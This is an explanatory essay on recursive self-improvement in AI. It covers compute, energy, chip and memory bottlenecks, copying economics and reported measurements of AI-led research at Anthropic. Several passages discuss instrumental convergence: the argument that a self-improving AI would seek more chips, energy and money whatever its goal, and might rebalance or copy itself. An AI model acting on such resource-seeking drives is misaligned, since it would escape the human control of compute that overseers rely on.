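# Resources and limits for a self-improving AI: compute, energy and the argument that it would seek more of both

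## Self-improving AI and the resources it runs on

A self-improving AI is an AI system, or a series of systems, whose work makes the next version more capable. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If each system helped build a better successor, they might achieve in months what would take human researchers years. How far the process could go depends partly on how hard the research is, and partly on the supply of computer chips and the electricity to run them, both of which take money and time to provide.

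### Good's argument and the present use of the term

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the passage at length. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also assumes, without saying so, that each better machine could design a better one in turn.

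Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not follow even when machines do all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the research may run short of something other than intelligence. Good's premises also concern only intellectual work. A better chip design still has to be manufactured, and a better AI model design has to be trained on a large amount of hardware before it is of any use.

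Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Two researchers who cowrote the economics paper surveyed these uses in a note for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do. Some writers apply the term to any process in which a model's abilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that needs no humans.

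Whether self-improvement has already begun depends on how it is defined. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defined it in September 2026 as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By that definition, it is well under way. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention, and nobody has shown such a system.

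*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the broad view of self-improving AI, which covers everything from humans doing almost all the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it. It also includes cases where the gains soon fade. Early, modest examples include AI systems that in 2016 found better procedures for training neural networks and in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices. The broad view has the advantage of treating automation as a matter of degree, since automation has in fact arrived gradually.

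### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computation available to an AI system. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and describe a chip's speed in operations per second.

An AI company uses compute in three ways. It uses training compute to create a model, as chips repeatedly adjust billions of the model's internal numbers until it performs well. It uses experimental compute to test research ideas, for instance by training two small models, one with a proposed change and one without, and comparing them. It uses inference compute to run finished models, either for customers or for its own research.

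Cunningham and colleagues model self-improvement as a loop through all of these. Human researchers and AI models, which run on inference compute, look for software improvements and test them with experimental compute. Successful improvements make training more efficient. The company then uses training compute and data to produce a more capable model, which it uses in the next round of research. A shortage at any point can weaken the loop. Many chips can serve more than one of these purposes, so a company that uses more of them to run its AI researchers may have fewer left for the next training run.

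Outsiders know little about how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

### Power, energy and effective compute

Power is the rate of energy use, in watts. One watt sustained for one second is one joule of energy, and one watt sustained for an hour is one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock therefore uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. The power supply limits how many chips can run at once, and the energy used determines much of the running cost.

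Both connect to compute through the efficiency of the hardware:

operations = power × time × operations per joule

A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and draws 1,000 watts (round figures for illustration) performs 10^12 operations per joule. If all 100 megawatts of the data centre's power went to such chips, they would perform 10^20 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^24 per day. A real data centre would do less, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power and chips rarely run at full speed.

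Software affects how much capability those operations produce. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. Their simplest measure is the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. That amount fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

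Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency. A laboratory with ten times the chips and software 700 times as efficient has 7,000 times the effective compute. The 700-fold figure needs some care, because gains at the scale of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, may not carry over fully to today's largest models, and matching its text prediction is a narrow test of ability. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller account would have to allow for both.

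The same multiplication applies to AI workers. In one model that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines, the amount of AI labour is the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it:

L = C × A

Here L is labour, C is compute and A is efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers on the same electricity. The essay describes this as an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the equation increases the number of workers but not their ability. Still, it shows why the amount of research can increase even if the stock of chips is fixed.

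### The state of automation in late 2026

AI systems have become good at some of the groundwork of research. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, meaning that their scores were too high for it to measure further progress. Reproducing other people's results is a prerequisite for original research, but it is much easier.

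More direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures for the share of its research that AI now does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company graded its work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

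Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic took these measurements of itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's concession that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. "Leads" also overstates Claude's role, because here it means finishing a task that a person assigned and supervised.

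Newer figures come from Anthropic's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its public share sale. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The value of Claude use inside the company first exceeded monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay, in April, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic calculated this value at the prices customers pay, which may differ greatly from what the computation cost, and a company about to sell shares has reason to present such numbers favorably. Still, the growth suggests that running AI researchers has become a substantial use of compute.

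OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, has stated a similar goal. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" toward building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. This is a company's forecast about its own product, and it doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI today.

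METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside check. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports the underlying estimate, based on benchmark scores, as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

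Lorica notes that the estimate of a doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. However, the company's own account may have erred on the low side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

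METR also found that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, although progress had only doubled. The staff may have overestimated, since their figure comes from informal polls and interviews, but the two numbers could also both be right. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made 55% of the work on a new model 12 times as fast and the other 45% took as long as before, the whole would finish about twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Waiting for chips to finish an experiment could be another.

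Most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people. METR's researchers understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's staff described signs that this might change soon. The evidence for all this remains thin. Public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

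### Who supplies the chips

None of these systems supplies its own resources. Chip makers manufacture the hardware, power companies generate the electricity, and customers and investors pay for both. At Anthropic, people decide how much compute Claude gets for research.

Full automation of research would not by itself give an AI control over its resources. An AI at level AL5 could identify a problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it with no human involved, while running entirely on machines that someone else had bought and could switch off. A system that also obtained its own chips, power and money remains hypothetical.

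A self-improving AI could not run without electricity, but it is unclear whether scarce resources would stop its growth or only slow it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic names energy and chip bottlenecks as one way current progress might stall, but that the company thinks a stall is unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback from self-improvement is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without growing inputs.

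Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants as means to something else. For a woman who saves money to visit her sister, the visit is a final goal and the money is an instrumental one. If the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, a self-improving AI would seek more chips and energy whatever its final goal was.

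## What would be scarce for an AI, compared with a human

A resource is anything that helps an agent reach a goal, given the agent's body and technology. Oxygen keeps a human alive but does nothing for a language model. Uranium ore became a source of energy only after physicists learned to split the atom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that the value of a resource depends on its possible uses, which depend on what an agent knows how to build.

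Something can be essential without being scarce. Humans need air more urgently than money, but almost nobody works for air because there is already enough of it. What would be scarce for an AI therefore depends on both what it needs and how much of that it already has.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

An input is a binding constraint if its shortage currently limits what an agent can do, so that more of any other input adds little or nothing. Economists measure scarcity by the shadow price, which is how much better off an agent would be with one more unit of an input. An input with a shadow price of zero isn't scarce, even if everything would stop without it.

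Take a data centre with a power supply of 100 megawatts and chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, cooling included (round figures for illustration). The supply can run about 71,400 chips, so:

chips running = the smaller of (chips on site) and 71,400

With 50,000 chips, the site draws 70 of its 100 megawatts, so one more chip would add a chip's worth of computation, while one more megawatt would add none. With 100,000 chips, the site would need 140 megawatts, so about 28,600 chips would stand idle. Another chip would then add no computation, but another megawatt would power 714 of the idle ones.

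Suppose an hour of one chip's work is worth $2.80 after the electricity bill. At the site with 50,000 chips, the shadow price of a chip is $2.80 an hour and that of power is zero. At the site with 100,000, the shadow price of a chip is zero, and each extra kilowatt is worth $2.00 an hour on top of the cost of electricity. Real sites shift more gradually from being limited by chips to being limited by power, because operators can run more chips at lower power and accept some loss of speed.

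The chip industry has a similar imbalance. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on their production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts, but a far smaller share of the advanced logic that does the arithmetic. More logic without more memory would have produced few extra AI chips. The shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out.

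### Human needs and machine needs

Humans and AIs need different things at the level of daily upkeep.

| | Human | AI in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food | Electricity |
| Surroundings | Oxygen and a narrow range of temperatures | Constant cooling, no oxygen |
| Rest | About eight hours of sleep a day | None, apart from maintenance |
| Place | Habitable land | Any site with power, cooling and a data link |
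| Lifespan | Decades | No fixed limit for the software, a few years at the leading edge for the chips |
| Producing a new worker | About 20 years of upbringing and education | One long training run, then copying |
| Thinking | One person's attention | Chips, memory and bandwidth |
| Learning | Experience and teaching | Data |
| Repair | Healing, with help from medicine | Spare parts |

Chips have short working lives mainly because better ones replace them. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. An AI can outlast many generations of chips because its software can move to new hardware, but it depends on factories to keep making replacements.

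A person can concentrate on only one hard problem at a time. This limit on attention has no exact counterpart in a machine, because an AI company can run as many copies of a model as its hardware can hold. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, often limits how fast each copy runs. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all the numbers that make up the model. A model with 100 billion numbers, stored at four bits each, takes up 50 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, according to the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so it can read the whole model 160 times a second and produce 160 tokens a second for a single user.

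The same chip can perform 9,000 trillion operations a second at that precision. Generating a token takes about two operations per number in the model, so the arithmetic alone would allow 45,000 tokens a second. The scarce resource here is bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Companies get round this by serving many users each time the chip reads the model, until those users' conversations fill the memory. Counts of operations can therefore be a misleading guide to how much AI the hardware can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that hardware capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold.

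Hunger is also unpleasant in itself, and most people value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom compares an AI with an intelligent alien. The alien would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, air, injury, disease, predators or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also care about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of these for its own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it would then need electricity only as a means of doing the counting.

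Bostrom's comparison shows that an artificial mind need not want what humans want, but it doesn't establish what any actual AI will want. He acknowledges that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models may also pick up some of these motives, because they learn from human writing.

Unlike a human, an AI can also be copied, which makes trained workers easy to produce. An operator can pause it for a month and store it on a disk that uses almost no power, so it can work when electricity is cheap and stop when it isn't. It can move to another suitable machine over a data link, so a particular building or chip matters less. Bostrom notes that for agents able to switch bodies or duplicate themselves, preserving one physical object "need not be an important instrumental value".

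The fourth ability is to run faster, which gives an AI more time to think but makes waiting a bigger handicap. The economist Hanson (1994) wrote in *If Uploads Come First* about "uploads", which are computer models of individual human brains. To a sped-up upload, the rest of the world would seem sluggish, and communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. At that speed, a system waiting seven days for an experiment would have the equivalent of 350 days of human thinking time.

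Despite these differences, humans and machines depend on the same physical resources. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) lists four that any activity requires, from computation to construction: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can still do work. Food and electricity are both free energy, and the same field can grow wheat or hold solar panels. In the long run, the main constraints are likely to be land and energy, which investment cannot expand, according to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*.

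### The running cost of one worker

A human brain uses about 20 watts and the whole body about 100, averaged over the day. An AI's consumption is harder to measure because one instance (a single running copy of a model) usually shares a machine with many others. Public figures for OpenAI allow a rough estimate.

OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or roughly the power used by 11 human bodies. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. It also estimated that, on tasks that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, could do, this hardware could match the daily output of about 7 million people working eight hours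 each.

Dividing the power by the number of workers gives about 77 watts per "digital worker", slightly less than a human body uses. But Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million workers, which means from 1,300 watts each down to 2.

Most of that uncertainty is about what counts as one worker. Comparing GPT-5's output with the speed of human thought, at 380 words a minute, gives about 80 million workers. Counting the tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks timed by METR gives between 2.4 and 24 million. If a worker is instead defined by the brain's raw computation, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 operations per second, the same chips would match only about 100,000 brains and use about 5 kilowatts for each, 250 times what a brain uses. Nobody knows very well how much computation a brain performs, but this suggests that it computes far more efficiently than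 a chip. The AI makes up for this by using its computation on the task, whereas a brain also runs a body and is occupied with other things for most of the day.

Public rental prices are harder to find. A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast put the yearly price of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $13 billion, in passing and without a source. That is about $1.50 an hour for each kilowatt, $1.70 for each H100-equivalent and 11 cents for each digital worker. Most of the money goes on hardware and buildings, and electricity makes up only about 7% of the total if it costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

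GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a human an hour. Epoch AI estimates that the model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, which implies about 2.4 joules per token. The energy and cost per task then compare as follows.

| One hour-long software task | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | 0.1 kWh for the body, of which 0.02 kWh for the brain | $50 to $100 in pay |
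| GPT-5 | 0.07 to 0.7 kWh | $0.10 to $1 in hardware rental, $1 to $10 at the customer's price |

The human figure counts only the energy the body uses during the hour of work. Adding a share of the energy it uses in the evenings and nights triples the figure to 0.3 kilowatt-hours per working hour. The human and the AI therefore use broadly similar amounts of energy, but the AI is much cheaper.

The hardware cost in the table may be too low. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* puts GPT-5's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for compute, at about 30%. If that held for every sale, compute would cost 70 cents to $7 per task. Part of the gap may come from the many free ChatGPT users, whose tokens cost money but bring in no revenue. Even $7 is a small fraction of an engineer's hourly pay.

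Completing a task also takes more resources on average than a single attempt, because some attempts fail. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task for Astra, and 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If every retry had the same chance of success, Astra would need about 55 minutes per success and Sol about 114. The true figures would be higher, because a model fails some tasks every time it tries them. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured agents on 500 coding problems and found that token use varied widely between problems and between runs on the same problem, so an average can be far from what a single run uses.

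These figures all cover tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. An AI that can fully substitute for a skilled worker while drawing 77 watts does not yet exist.

### How copying turns compute into workers

If such a worker did exist, a company could make more of them as fast as it could find hardware. On Epoch AI's central estimate, each H100-equivalent supplied about 15 digital workers. A company with 10,000 idle H100-equivalents could therefore add about 150,000 workers almost at once, whereas a country would need 20 years to raise and educate that many people. If there was useful work to do, the company would soon put its spare compute to use. Hardware would then replace workers as the binding constraint.

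Hanson used the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer to show what this would do to wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy then competes with her for work, which lowers the wage a little. As long as the wage stays above her minimum, she has reason to agree to another copy, and the copies can borrow the price of their own hardware and repay it from their earnings. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves, but a few willing ones would be enough, because they could multiply until they filled the market. The wage would fall close to the lowest that any of those lawyers would accept.

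In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave the resulting wage as a sum:

wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + a margin

The margin above running cost is whatever it takes to bring at least two trained competitors into each type of job. The cost of training matters less as the number of copies grows, because it is spread across them. If training a specialist costs $10 million, each copy has to earn back $10,000 with 1,000 copies, but only $10 with a million. At that point, running the copies accounts for most of the cost.

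But running costs need not be low. If chips are scarce, the copies compete for them, rents rise, and the owners of the hardware collect the gains. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for human workers in an economy where compute can do all valuable work. Their wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce their work, which is what that compute could earn in its best alternative use. Fortune (2026) reports his conclusion that compute would replace skill as the scarce resource. Restrepo adds that some jobs might never be automated because the compute would have better uses.

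The fall in wages also depends on who controls the copying. Hanson expected some families of uploads to centralise decisions about copying to keep prices up. AI companies already control the copying of their models, which helps to explain how OpenAI could charge more for GPT-5 than it cost to run. Competition between companies would reduce this margin, and so would stolen copies.

Selection might further reduce what AI systems spend on things other than new copies of themselves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) compares AI systems that help to produce their successors with organisms, and argues that the version that spreads fastest comes to dominate. A version that put all its earnings into new copies would outnumber one that spent some of them on anything else. This is less relevant today, when people choose which models to train and run.

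An AI could not relieve every shortage by copying itself. A thousand copies would have to wait as long as one for the same experiment to finish. Hanson thought a large family of copies would also be at a disadvantage in creative work, because its members would think too much alike.

### How a rational system would divide its resources

A system with limited compute has to decide how much to give each part of its work, as well as how many copies to run. Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed a rule for this called the resource balance principle. His example is the design of a human body. A bigger heart pumps blood better and bigger lungs take in more air, but they compete for space in the chest. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should move space from the lungs to the heart. The design is best when a little more space would do equal good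 in either.

He applies the same reasoning to software. A system has to divide its hardware between memory and processing, and its memory between the things it might remember. It should keep a detailed record of anything likely to improve an important decision, compress what matters less, and forget the rest. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the rule to how a system divides its effort among mathematical theorems.

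In symbols, if V is the value that the system gets from giving amounts x₁, x₂ and so on to its parts, the best division satisfies:

∂V/∂x₁ = ∂V/∂x₂ = … = λ

Each term on the left is the marginal return to one part, or the extra value from giving that part slightly more of the shared resource. Their common value, λ, is the resource's shadow price.

Suppose an AI has 100 chips to divide between finding ideas and testing them, and that x chips for ideas and y chips for tests yield a value of 3√x + 4√y. An equal split yields about 49.5. At that point another chip would add about 0.21 if it went to ideas and 0.28 if it went to tests, so the AI should move chips to testing. The best split is 36 for ideas and 64 for tests, where another chip would add about 0.25 to either and the total is 50, only 1% more than the equal split. An AI could therefore get most of the benefit from a roughly sensible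 division, but a badly unbalanced one, with 90 chips for ideas and 10 for tests, would yield only about 41.

The rule doesn't apply to a part whose first unit would bring less than the last unit given to each of the others. That part should get nothing. The rule is also little help when a system needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as the data centre needs 1.4 kilowatts for every chip. To apply the rule, the system also has to work out its marginal returns, which takes computation.

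*Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI agents pay for their own tokens, and it shows how much that last condition can matter. The researchers gave agents 234 tasks to trade and complete, and set the base reward at five times what a standard model would spend on the task. Deciding how to trade a contract used the same number of tokens whatever the contract's size. A contract for a single task earned too little to cover those tokens, so the researchers bundled tasks together. Humans face the same problem when haggling over a small sum takes more time than the sum is worth.

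The principle applies to more than machines, and Omohundro points out that economists and ecologists already use versions of it. But a self-improving AI could act on it much faster than living things can. A person can't exchange lung capacity for a larger heart, and evolution takes many generations to make that change, while a program that could rewrite itself might change the balance among its own parts in an afternoon. Omohundro expects this rebalancing to be one of the first things a self-improving system would do.

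### Access and ownership

Shadow prices also depend on what an agent is allowed to use. Suppose a warehouse contains 1,000 unsold chips and an AI has no money to buy them. Another thousand chips in the warehouse would be worth nothing to the AI, because its binding constraint is access.

A person with no money still has a working body, free air and, in most countries, the legal right to sell their labour and keep the pay. An AI runs on other people's machines and has no general legal standing to own property or sign contracts in its own name, so a person or company must hold the bank account and the contract with the data centre. Money would help an AI only if it had an account to keep it in and a seller willing to deal with it.

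Hanson assumes much of this in his argument about copying. His uploads earn wages, take out loans and buy their own hardware, all of which requires courts and lenders that recognise them. He saw that the main limits on their numbers would be economic and political, and asked who would pay for the copies and "who would try how hard to stop them?" For present AI systems, the company that owns the model pays for the copies and decides whether to stop them.

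Even rich buyers with full legal standing can't always get the hardware they want. With memory suppliers sold out, major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three large memory makers. Since October 2022 the US government has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers still brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute.

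## Whether self-improvement could continue on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose an AI company bought no more chips once its models could do all of its research. It could still improve its software, and better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which could then improve the software again. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps speeding up in this way, without any growth in chips or human researchers.

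Companies will go on buying chips, but it is still useful to assume a fixed stock because software changes much faster than chip factories can expand. Over a few months, a company has to work with roughly the hardware it has. If progress could accelerate even on fixed hardware, a shortage of new chips alone would not stop it.

### The bottleneck argument

The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Researchers have to test their ideas because nobody can reliably tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory can run only so many experiments a month, however many AI researchers it has. The researchers could waste fewer experiments by planning them better, but those gains would eventually run out, and any extra researchers would then be waiting for the same machines. Ideas also get harder to find,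 so each improvement would take more experiments than the last and progress would slow.

Most of these steps are hard to dispute, but the move from "research needs experiments" to "more thinking can't make up for a lack of experiments" is weak. A careless team might need a hundred training runs to settle a question that a careful team could settle with five. The argument works only if reductions like this are small compared with the growth in AI researchers.

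### Elasticity of substitution

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with too few cars gains almost nothing by hiring more drivers, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero. Machines can replace workers in many farm jobs, so the elasticity between them is higher. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed supply of one puts a ceiling on output. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

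The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here F is research output, E is experimental compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Suppose experimental compute stays at 1 while research labour rises from 1 to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/E + 1/L), which gives 2 ÷ 1.001, or just under 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(E × L), which gives about 32. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output is (½ × √1 + ½ × √1,000)², or about 266.

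| Research labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in researchers yields most of the possible gain, and a further hundredfold increase adds less than a fifth of a unit. For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling in this example is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

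Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used this formula to state the objection precisely before answering it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that estimates for labour and physical capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If AI research were similar, unlimited researchers on today's chips could speed it up by a factor of between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a maximum speed-up of between five and six times, even with unlimited, perfect AI researchers.

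### Evidence from four laboratories

An elasticity estimated for manufacturing may not apply to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training.

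They estimate the elasticity, σ, from how strongly firms respond to prices. A firm trying to minimize the cost of its research will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the firm to use 2% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of the calculation. When they used raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which made compute and labour strong substitutes. It was −0.10 when they instead used the number of "near-frontier" experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the largest training runs. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments could not replace each other.

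The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute were a complement to labour, the laboratories should have spent a growing share of their budgets on people as its price fell, but the share spent on compute grew instead. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that size costs five times as much. The laboratories kept paying for these experiments as their price rose, which suggests that they could not easily do without them.

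Random error doesn't explain the gap. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu calculated to allow for faulty data (0.66 and 0.42), the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and neither includes 1. The answer therefore depends on whether the input is raw compute or experiments. One technical reason to favour experiments is that adding the size of training runs to the first calculation completely changed its result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

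But the data behind the second result are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge, so their data can't be used to detect a laboratory replacing experiments with staff. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed with prices, and is zero if they didn't.

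Even the one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio of experiments to training would do no harm if the ratio stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive.

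### Davidson's replies to the objection

Before these estimates existed, Davidson gave seven reasons to think compute would limit AI research less than the economic figures suggest. Some of the reasons are much stronger than others.

Two of them concern the quality of the economic evidence. Estimates of the elasticity are notoriously messy, and most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. A software intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Both points are fair, but the true elasticity could just as well be lower than the estimates as higher.

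Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, closer to 1. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms given an influx of workers can't use them well at first but later invent methods that suit the new balance. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks, although finding out which new methods work might itself take experiments. Davidson imagines an extreme case in which AIs do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking fully replaces compute. This fails on a fixed stock of chips because AIs also use chips to think. A large model performs billions of operations to produce one token, so using it to do a single multiplication would be extremely wasteful. Davidson agrees that this isn't feasible in practice.

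His point about the quality of researchers is stronger. Economic estimates describe the effect of more workers, but self-improving AI would also produce smarter ones. The Forethought note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence for that number. Cunningham and colleagues report some evidence that AI judgement is improving. In a comparison by Anthropic, one of its models beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Better decisions reduce the number of wasted experiments, while faster thinking helps less because it doesn't shorten the experiments.

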